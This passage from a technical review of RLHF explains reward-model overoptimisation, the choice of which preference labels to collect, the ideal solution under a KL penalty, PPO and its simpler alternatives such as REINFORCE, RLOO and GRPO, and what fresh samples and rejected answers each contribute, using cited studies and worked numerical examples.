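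The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. According to Aouad and colleagues, quality also rises and then falls with these methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a severe case with an online version of DPO, in which an automatic judge labels new answers during training. When the judge was a weak model, some language models won more than 90% of comparisons according to that judge while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points.

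### Which answers people should judge

As training changes the language model, its answers become less and less like the ones people judged at the start. The reward model then has to score the kind of answer least represented in its training data. Collecting judgements during training, known as online collection, lets people judge answers similar to those the language model currently writes.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF. They sampled new answers from the model as it trained, sent them to human judges and retrained the reward model on the results. Collecting judgements during training mattered for summarisation but not for simpler tasks, such as continuing a text in a cheerful style. It also made the software more complicated and label quality harder to check, so they recommended collecting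 labels in batches instead of continuously.

Active selection goes further by choosing which of the model's answers to show a judge, to avoid paying for judgements that the reward model can already predict. If the reward model correctly gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the judge's choice provides only 0.29 bits of information on average.

Picking the pairs with predictions closest to 50% isn't a good rule, though, because such a prediction can mean either that the reward model hasn't learned which answer people prefer or that it has learned the two are about equally good. Asghari and colleagues distinguish these cases by giving the reward model 100 slightly different heads, each of which predicts the choice. They generate 16 answers to each prompt and ask for a judgement on the pair whose predictions vary most between heads.

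In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". A judge might choose either answer in the first pair, but the choice would give almost no information about what makes an answer good.

This method, combined with online training, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active selection found two- to fivefold reductions, on narrower sets of prompts.

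They also claim that a million labels would match a billion under ordinary RLHF. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, with one choice for each, so the claim extrapolates the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels. When a curve is nearly flat, a small lead in win rate corresponds to a very large number of labels, and a small error in the fit changes that number greatly.

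There are reasons for caution about even the measured tenfold saving. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback, both supplied the labels and judged the final answers. A method that learned this model's quirks faster would appear to learn human preferences faster. The baseline's labels were all for answers from the original model, so the saving combines the benefit of labelling answers from the updated model with the benefit of choosing which answers to label. The paper also deliberately omits details that others would need to reproduce its results.

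Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of choosing which pairs to label. They labelled fresh answers in every run, but picked the pairs at random in some runs and by active selection in others. Active selection didn't consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. But for one fragile model, Gemma-2B, it prevented the collapses in general ability that occurred in some of the random runs.

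The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which favoured prompts with varied answers and then pairs with a large predicted gap in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a large gap means the model already gives one answer a high probability of winning, so the label adds little unless the model is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for disagreement between predictions. Oh and colleagues also used models of at most 7 billion parameters, and automatic judges in place of people. The evidence for online collection is therefore stronger than the evidence for active selection. Neither study has yet shown a large saving with human judges.

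The best judgements to collect also depend on the training method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for building preference datasets, found that picking the best single answer and picking the most informative pair are different tasks. Comparing two poor answers with different faults can teach a reward model which fault people mind more, but neither answer is worth imitating. A dataset designed to train a good reward model may therefore be a poor source of SFT targets.

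## How reinforcement learning uses the reward, and why it is hard to run

Once a reward model can score any answer, RLHF has to make high-scoring answers more probable. Simply maximising the average score works badly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the language model with the highest average score would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to a prompt, or share it among answers that tie. This would happen even if the scores matched people's preferences perfectly.

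RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for the reference model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

J(p) = (average reward of p's answers) − β KL(p, p₀)

where β is the price of movement, in points of reward per nat of KL divergence. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

### The best possible model under the penalty

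This objective has an exact solution. KL divergence is an average over the model's own answers, so both terms fit into one sum over all possible answers y:

J(p) = Σ p(y) [r(y) − β log(p(y) / p₀(y))]

Now multiply each answer's original probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to one:

q(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the sum gives

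J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, q)

The first term doesn't depend on p. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is q itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief and the rewards as evidence that updates it.

Adding the same constant to every reward changes Z but not q. This suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, in which only the gaps between scores are meaningful. The ratio of any two answers' probabilities changes by a factor of e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. At β = 1, this factor equals the odds that a judge prefers one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and multiplies the ratio by 2.7.

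In the four-answer example, the rewards of A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so at β = 1 the formula multiplies their starting probabilities by 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. The products add up to 4.70, and dividing each product by that total gives the row for β = 1.

| β | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL divergence from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |
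| 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.55 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.69 | 1.399 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.303 |

One ideal round of picking from pairs raised the mean reward to 1.54 at a KL divergence of 0.157 nats, and β = 2 gives almost exactly the same result. Two rounds raised it to 2.08 at 0.587 nats, close to the row for β = 1. No model can have a higher mean reward than q at the same KL divergence, because it would then also beat q on J. Picking comes close to this limit. After one, two and three rounds, it achieves mean rewards of 1.54, 2.08 and 2.51, while the highest possible at the same KL divergences are 1.58, 2.13 and 2.54.

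In this idealised setting, the main advantage of RLHF is that it can move the model further from its starting point. Developers can lower β and train again with the same reward model, whereas each further round of picking preferred answers needs people to judge a new set.

Korbak and colleagues mention that their account did not explain why the mean reward in an earlier RLHF experiment rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for q produces this pattern when rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reweighting then raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This matches the part of Aouad and colleagues' limit that depends on KL divergence.

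Real training runs use much smaller values of β than the example. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used 0.05 when they reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. At that setting, a one-point difference in score multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e^20, or nearly 500 million. The solution q would then put almost all its probability on answers with scores near the top. A run that ends with a usable model has probably stopped well short of q, in which case the result depends on the run's length and step size as well as β.

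*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold. At the same KL divergence, a penalised model scored higher on the reward model than an unpenalised one but earned no more true reward.

### One training step

Nobody can compute q for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Reinforcement learning approaches it through small updates based on samples. Once the reward model has scored a batch of fresh answers, software deducts the KL penalty and a baseline, which is an estimate of the score that the model would usually get. Finally, it changes the parameters in proportion to

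(R − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where R is the score after the penalty and b is the baseline. The difference R − b is the advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Fine-tuning on preferred answers uses the same gradient, with a weight of one for each answer it keeps and zero for each answer it discards.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the updates less noisy. It doesn't change the average update, because ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own samples. In the four-answer example, subtracting the mean turns the rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into advantages of −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the model has one adjustable number per answer, this cuts the variance of a single-sample update by about two thirds. Without a baseline, the noise also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every score would leave the preferences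 unchanged, but the variance would be about 150 times what it is with the baseline.

The baseline rises as the model improves. B's advantage is zero at the start, but it has fallen to −0.55 by the time the mean reward reaches 1.55, so training then makes B less likely.

### Clipping and the value model in PPO

Generating text is slow, so PPO uses each batch of answers for several updates. Huang and colleagues made four passes over every batch of 512 answers. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated model. PPO corrects for this with a ratio, ρ, which is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With g for the advantage, PPO maximises

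min(ρg, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) g)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the batch can raise that probability to about 0.12, after which the formula becomes flat and the push stops. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at about 0.08. A token that has moved the wrong way still gets a full correction.

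PPO also takes its baseline from a second trained network, the value model. The reward model gives a single score at the end of an answer, so it doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered the score. After each token, the value model predicts the final reward. If its prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.2 when the answer gives a wrong date, PPO can lower the probability of the date in particular. The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on these predictions. At λ = 1, each token's advantage uses the reward that followed, which is accurate on average but noisy. At λ = 0, it uses only the value model's next prediction, which is less noisy but includes that model's errors.

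This requires four models at once: the language model, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. SFT needs only the language model. For models with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the parameters of all four take about 56 gigabytes, and the two models being trained need several times their own size for gradients and the optimiser's records. Even on machines with eight H100 processors, Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models to slower memory for their 6.9-billion-parameter runs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a way to use less memory by keeping one full model and representing the other three as small sets of extra weights attached to it.

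### How hard is it in practice?

Other researchers were having similar trouble when Liu and colleagues called RLHF's optimisation extremely challenging. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe PPO training as sensitive to its settings and prone to repeated failure. They found that the length of the answers, their perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model) and the KL divergence from the starting model were better signs of whether a run was healthy than a rising reward or falling loss. They concluded that limits on how far the model could change mattered most for stability, and combined the most useful limits in a version of PPO called PPO-max, which allowed longer runs.

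Open-source software has since added many such adjustments. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training framework, lists eleven, including starting the value model from the reward model's weights and freezing the language model while the value model catches up. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* reports much better results from rescaling the advantages in each batch, but its models still gradually got worse late in PPO training.

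Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that affect the result, some of them easy to miss. For example, many programs use the same special token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a standard length. Training software ignores padding, so a model trained this way may never learn to stop. Another detail is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. This changes the token probabilities from one calculation to the next, so PPO's ratio is no longer exactly 1 at the start of a batch.

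With these details in place, PPO worked without a search for good settings. The researchers used the same learning rate for SFT, reward modelling and PPO, and trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

In two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the models wrote summaries without spaces between words. GPT-3.5 preferred these to the human summaries less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs had increased the objective J, even after KL penalties of about 2.5 and 4.3 points. PPO had worked as designed, and the reward model was at fault. At this size, the reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, worse than chance, while the two larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. Researchers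 may therefore blame the optimiser for failures caused by an imperfect reward.

Other failures are harder to attribute to the reward model alone. Asghari and colleagues found that in online RLHF, where judgements arrive during training, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model delayed the collapse but reduced performance. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which gave each sampled answer a slight push upwards. They also replaced the fixed reference model in the penalty with a moving average of the model's recent parameters.

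### Removing parts of PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the difficulty comes from using PPO, which researchers developed for systems that start from random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin a run. After pretraining and SFT, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so its updates are less erratic.

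They tested this by removing or varying parts of PPO. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Rewards were highest when λ was 1, the setting that relies least on the value model's predictions, and fell steadily as λ decreased.

The researchers then replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that amounts to the basic training step already described. It treats a whole answer as one action with one reward and needs no value model. They used the average of past rewards as a baseline. They also tried REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a variant that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. For comparison, they included RAFT, a form of expert iteration that uses SFT on the highest-scoring of several new answers. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers from the datasets.

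| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (% won) | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B (% won) | Dialogue, Llama 7B (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, best of 4 answers | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The gap between PPO and REINFORCE on the Llama model is suspiciously large. PPO's answers there averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO, so PPO may have converged on very short replies that better tuning would have avoided. The three-point difference on summaries is probably a fairer estimate of the gap. If PPO was badly tuned, that would still be evidence that it is easy to get wrong, even for specialists.

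RAFT did better than PPO in all three tests, so a team that has a reward model can get much of its benefit without reinforcement learning. RLOO made better use of the same samples than RAFT did. With two answers per prompt, its reward model scores roughly matched or beat those of RAFT with four, and it lost less reward when the researchers added random noise to the scores.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, also replaces the value model with a comparison between answers to the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipping. If four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 3, GRPO subtracts their mean of 1 and divides by their standard deviation of 1.22, which gives advantages of about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. RLOO would give about −1.33, −1.33, 0 and 2.67. Lambert shows that without the division, the two methods' advantages differ only by a constant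 factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between scores, so scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A small difference can be genuine when an automatic check supplies the reward, but a gap of 0.01 between a reward model's scores may be mostly error, and GRPO would train on it as if it were a large gap.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes PPO as the standard for RLHF, but says it gains stability by using more resources. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, report that recent work favours the simpler GRPO and REINFORCE-style methods. These remove the value model, which reduces the number of models in memory from four to three. According to Lambert, many teams that train reasoning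 models with automatically checked answers also drop the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model either. Dropping the penalty would be riskier with a learned reward model, because the penalty helps keep answers within the range that the reward model can score reliably.

### New problems with large models and long answers

Training with the simpler algorithms is still unreliable at some scales. Lambert reports that ratios for individual tokens can become erratic in long answers and in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. A single token with a huge ratio can dominate an update. Clipping can instead leave a token with no update if its ratio has moved too far. This is especially likely for rare tokens that begin an important step in the reasoning.

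Two newer algorithms deal with this differently. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer has a ratio of 5 and the others have a ratio of 1, the answer's ratio is only 1.016. Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) keeps a separate ratio for each token but limits how large a weight it can be, so every token still contributes to the update. Both came from organisations training very large models, and Lambert notes that they have been studied less in smaller academic experiments and may help less there.

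Even how the software averages over tokens affects training. If every answer counts equally, each token in a four-token answer has a weight of 0.25 and each token in a seven-token answer has a weight of 0.14. A long bad answer then receives a weaker correction per token than a short one. Counting all tokens equally avoids this but gives long answers more influence overall. Lambert says the best choice depends on the training setup.

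Generating answers is the other bottleneck. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer, and one slow answer can leave most of the processors idle until the batch finishes. Many systems therefore generate and train at the same time on separate processors. This saves time, but the answers come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the software has to correct for the difference and cap the corrections to keep training stable.

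Lambert judges that RLHF still needs far more computing, data and time than simple instruction tuning. The claim that RLHF is extremely hard to optimise fits the experience of teams building PPO from scratch in 2023. By 2024, a team training a model of about 7 billion parameters had public code, a list of known pitfalls and simpler algorithms that performed at least as well in the published tests. Teams training much larger models still face problems that standard methods don't fully solve.

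### Why more samples can mean fewer judgements

Korbak and colleagues separate two ways that training can fail. The rewards may define the wrong target, or the optimiser may not get close enough to the target they define. Human judgements help define the right target. Once a reward model exists, getting closer to its target takes only generated answers and computation.

In Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward models learned from 92,858 judged pairs. PPO then generated a million answers, nearly 11 per judgement, while going through about 117,000 prompts between eight and nine times. Asghari and colleagues' online method generates 16 answers to each of 64 prompts that receive a judgement and 16 to each of another 64 that don't. That makes 32 answers per judgement, or about 640,000 by the time it has used 20,000 labels, compared with two per judgement for Binary FeedME. When Asghari and colleagues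 updated the language model directly from the judgements, without a reward model, the results were worse than with one.

Reinforcement learning needs so many samples because it can only reinforce answers that the model writes. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a probability of one in ten thousand and scores 5 points higher than every other answer. At β = 1, the ideal solution raises its probability to about 1.5%. Picking from pairs would need at least eight rounds, each with new judgements, to match that increase. RLHF can match it with no new judgements, but the model has to write about 10,000 answers, on average, before the best one first appears, and the reward model must then give it a high score.

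## What rejected answers and fresh samples each add

RLHF differs from fine-tuning on preferred answers in two ways. It lowers the probability of bad answers, which researchers call a negative gradient, and it trains on answers that the model writes during training, called on-policy or fresh samples. Developers can use either technique without the other. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts common methods by these two properties and also records whether each method makes several updates on the same fresh sample.

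| Method | Fresh samples | Several updates per fresh sample | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO and a close relative, IPO | No | – | Yes |
| Preferred-FT, Binary FeedME | No | – | No |
| One round of best-of-n or reward-weighted imitation | No | – | No |
| Repeated best-of-n or reward-weighted imitation, ReST | Yes | Yes | No |

Preferred-FT is SFT on the chosen answer in each pair. Reward-weighted imitation, usually called reward-weighted regression (RWR), trains on every sampled answer with a weight of e^(r/β), which is always positive, where r is the answer's score. REINFORCE subtracts a baseline from each score, so answers that score below the baseline get a negative weight.

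Fresh samples bring no new human judgements, so any gain has to come from making better use of the same information.

Imitation could in principle match RLHF, but it would need an enormous number of samples. If the reference model wrote that many answers and SFT weighted each by e^(r/β), the weighted answers would follow q, the best possible model under RLHF's penalty. With a realistic number of samples and the small values of β common in practice, the highest-scoring sample gets nearly all the weight, so SFT would in effect copy one answer per prompt.

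### Covering every good answer or settling on a few

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and the two methods use opposite orders. We write p for the model being trained and q for the target.

KL(q, p) = Σ q log(q/p) for imitation

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q) for RLHF

The first becomes very large if the model almost never gives an answer that is common under the target. It is called mode-covering because it pushes the model to cover every peak, or mode, of the target. The second becomes very large if the model often gives an answer that is rare under the target, but increases only slightly if the model leaves out one of several good answers. It is called mode-seeking because the model can settle on one peak.

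Both equal zero when p and q are identical, so the choice wouldn't matter if training ran to completion on a model that could fit q exactly. Developers usually stop much earlier. Tajwar and colleagues work out what a single training step does when the model has one adjustable score per answer. With η for the step size, the score of each answer changes by

η(q − p) for imitation

η p [log(q/p) + KL(p, q)] for RLHF

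Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, one that the model already gives fairly often and one that it rarely gives, plus a bad answer that it gives most of the time. With η = 1, one step produces these probabilities:

| Answer | Start | Target | After one imitation step | After one RLHF step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, fairly common | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.437 | 0.518 |
| Good, rare | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.093 | 0.067 |
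| Bad | 0.650 | 0.100 | 0.470 | 0.415 |

Imitation raises the rare good answer's score most, because that answer is furthest below its target. RLHF mainly raises the common good answer's score and pushes it past its target. The two good answers together reach 58% under RLHF and 53% under imitation. RLHF has therefore made more progress for a user who wants one good reply, though with some loss of variety.

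The factor p in the RLHF formula is also a weakness, because it means training hardly changes the score of a very rare good answer. RLHF can therefore only reinforce what the model already writes.

Tajwar and colleagues class repeated imitation of fresh samples as mode-seeking too. Their proof for that case assumes that such methods optimise the same objective as RLHF, so it is less complete than their proof for reinforcement learning. But the four-answer example supports their classification, since repeated picking concentrated the probability on the best answers.

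### Experiments that separate the two

The paper's first experiment uses an artificial task small enough to control completely. A tiny transformer writes 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, numbered 0 to 99. Each token has a known score, and the reward is the average of the 10 scores. The reference model is most likely to pick tokens around 15. In the easy version, the score peaks at token 20, so good answers are already common. In the hard version, it peaks at token 70. The reference model picks a token within ten places of 70 only about 5% of the time, so it almost never writes ten good tokens in a row.

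With a fixed total number of samples, drawing small batches from the latest model worked better than drawing large batches and training on them for longer. Stale samples hurt performance much more in the hard version. On a fixed set of answers from the reference model, IPO, which has a negative gradient, scored higher than imitating the best of 10 answers. Adding a penalty on the nine losing answers brought best-of-10 imitation up to IPO's level.

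They then trained language models on preference pairs that followed simple rules about length. In the Min Length task, the shorter answer always won. Skew Length used the same rule, but the researchers cut 95% of the answers short, so the pairs differed from the reference model's writing. Unlike in the first experiment, the methods that used fresh samples had to rely on a reward model learned from the pairs.

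| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Hard token task (best possible is 1) | Final length, Min Length (best is 0) | Final length, Skew Length (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on fixed pairs | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| DPO or IPO on fresh pairs | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Combining fresh samples with a negative gradient did best or tied for best on every task. On one graphics processor, DPO on fresh pairs, which combines the two, took 0.4 hours for each length task, while PPO took between 5 and 7 hours and RWR took 15.5.

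It is harder to tell from these numbers what rejected answers and fresh samples each add. PPO and RWR both use fresh samples, but PPO shortened the answers much more than RWR in Min Length and not in Skew Length. The results also varied a lot, with a reported spread of 25.4 around PPO's 20.5 and 36.7 around RWR's 65.5. DPO on fixed pairs did almost perfectly in Min Length, but the task favours it because moving away from long answers is always right there, however far the model goes. People may prefer shorter answers too, but they would not prefer an empty one.

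The full-scale tests used ordinary instructions, with reward models in place of human judges. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm's instructions, fresher samples led to higher rewards with both RWR and REINFORCE. On fixed pairs, DPO improved the reward more than fine-tuning on preferred answers did. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from several different models.

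Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers that the models had not trained on. Fine-tuning on preferred answers raised both, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment, and left almost no gap between them. DPO produced a gap in both tests. In the Mistral model, it raised the probability of preferred answers and lowered that of rejected ones. In the smaller Pythia model, it lowered both, and the lost probability went to other answers that nobody had judged, which could be better or worse.

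### When imitation is enough

A third length task, Mode Length, rewarded answers whose length was close to 203, the average in the dataset. All the methods did about equally well, and how fresh the samples were barely mattered. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that imitating preferred answers can be enough when the best answers are already likely under the reference model. When they are unlikely, fresh samples usually help. A negative gradient also helps, particularly when the judged answers differ from what the reference model writes.

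They expect human preferences to fall into the harder case, because judges tend to favour answers much longer than the reference model's. AlpacaFarm fits this pattern, since PPO more than doubled the length of answers there. But if some of that preference is bias, the reward model's scores overstate how much users benefit from a method that reaches longer answers faster.

Developers who already have a reward model can check the condition before choosing a method. If the best of 4 reference answers scores almost as well as the best of 1,000, good answers are common and imitation loses little. A large difference means the best answers are rare.

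### Fresh samples without a negative gradient

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses fresh samples without the negative gradient. The term covers several forms of expert iteration, in which either a reward model or an automatic check can score the answers. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe RAFT, the version in which the latest model generates each new batch of answers and training continues from that model.

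ReST draws a large batch of answers and fine-tunes on it several times before drawing another, keeping only higher-scoring answers each time. An earlier method, STaR, fine-tunes the original pretrained model in every round instead of the latest one. It generates one answer per problem, and for difficult problems it puts the correct result in the prompt so the model only has to write the reasoning.

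Reusing a batch of samples for several updates saves generation time, but it harms imitation sooner than it harms PPO. In Tajwar and colleagues' Min Length task, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. Best-of-n imitation improved with two updates per sample, then got worse with more. PPO's clipping stops updates from answers that no longer resemble the current model's. SFT has no such check, so training on old samples moves the model back towards the version that generated them.

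*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its chat models with rejection sampling and then PPO. Meta collected more than a million human comparisons over several rounds and updated its reward models with each new round. It trained the early versions of the chat model using only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, then ran PPO on the resulting model to produce the last version. Rejection sampling compares many answers to each prompt from one fixed model, while PPO samples fewer answers per prompt but updates the model after each batch. Meta generated the candidate answers for rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the smaller models on the best ones, a form of distillation.

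*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer sequence. After a round of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to collect about 600,000 reasoning answers from the resulting model. It added about 200,000 other examples, fine-tuned its pretrained model on the whole set and then ran reinforcement learning again. Rejection sampling let the pretrained model learn from the results of the earlier round before the next one began.

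The university-led study *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) looks at why the order might help. The researchers prompted a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to solve school maths problems using different strategies, such as working backwards. They kept up to 64 correct solutions per problem, one for each strategy, and fine-tuned the model on them before running GRPO.

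The fine-tuning alone barely raised accuracy. On average across six benchmarks, the original model solved 11.1% of problems in a single attempt, the model trained on 64 solutions per problem solved 11.5%, and STaR reached 13.0%. But after GRPO, the models that had learned several strategies beat both STaR followed by GRPO and GRPO alone. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems they solved was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone, depending on the benchmark.

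RRV and colleagues explain this by the size of a reinforcement learning update. If the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε, a positive update changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². If N tokens are equally likely, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). The factor is about 0.0001 for a token at 99% and 0.19 for one of four equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore has very little effect on a model that always starts a solution in the same way. Fine-tuning on varied answers creates alternatives that reinforcement learning can then select among.

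### What rejected answers add

Most recent attempts to isolate the value of rejected answers use maths problems, because a program can check the final result. This makes rejected answers easy to collect, and their labels are almost always correct.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) report the largest benefit in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They began with SFT on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had the fine-tuned model write its own solutions and trained on the correct ones, which was as effective as doubling the original data. But SFT on correct answers alone also reinforces wrong or irrelevant steps in solutions that still end with the right number. With a fixed set of problems, adding more of the model's own correct solutions eventually stopped helping or made results worse.

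Adding more data to standard DPO on correct and incorrect solutions brought little further improvement. The researchers therefore looked for the step where each incorrect solution went wrong. They had the model complete the solution many times after each step and found the first step after which it usually failed. DPO then lowered the probability of the solution up to and including that step. They claim this matched the effect of eight times as much SFT data.

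Since the model's own correct answers already accounted for a factor of two, the incorrect ones added roughly a factor of four. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate fell with the amount of data D roughly as D^−0.15 on the GSM8K benchmark and D^−0.05 on MATH, which is harder. Eight times the data therefore reduces errors by only about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold gain is also measured in synthetic problems, not human judgements. Finding the bad step takes many extra checks per solution, which is practical when the checks are automatic but would be expensive with people.

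Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. They trained two models on maths problems, using four answers per prompt, and tuned each method separately. Their RAFT++ method adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT.

| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B (% correct) | Llama 3.2 3B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
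| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, and plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both. RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 to 200 rounds. After that, GRPO overtook it because the answers of the model trained with RAFT++ had become too alike for the model to find new solutions.

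The researchers attribute most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE to the prompts it skips. When all four answers to a prompt are wrong, they get the same score, so GRPO's advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. Their version of REINFORCE gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 with no baseline, so it makes all four less likely without indicating what the model should write instead. A variant of REINFORCE that drops prompts whose answers are all wrong or all correct matched GRPO.

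Clipping also mattered more than it did in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, where removing it did no harm. RAFT with probability ratios but no clipping did worse than RAFT without ratios or clipping.

Setlur and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, and RRV and colleagues all use checkable answers, so their results only partly apply to human preferences. A rejected answer in maths is wrong, but one that people reject in a comparison may be excellent and only slightly worse than its rival. Lowering its probability can hurt if most of the model's other answers are worse. Human labels also contain more errors, and with a negative gradient each error lowers the probability of the better answer as well as raising that of the worse one.

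Ahmadian and colleagues' earlier experiments are closer to learning from human judgements, because their reward models learned from preference data. With four answers per prompt, RLOO, which also learns from the low-scoring answers, beat RAFT by 0.8 to 4.7 points. Using the low-scoring answers adds a consistent but modest gain once the model has fresh samples and a good way of choosing among them.

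Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, test the two kinds of feedback separately, also with a reward model trained on human preferences. Their method, PMPO, had Gemma 2B write four answers to each of 500,000 prompts, accepted the two with the highest scores and rejected the other two. It then maximised

α E_acc[log p] − (1 − α) E_rej[log p] − β KL(p₀, p)

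where E_acc and E_rej are averages over accepted and rejected answers, and p₀ is the reference model. Accept-only training used α = 1 and β = 0, reject-only used α = 0 and β = 2, and the combined version set both to 0.5.

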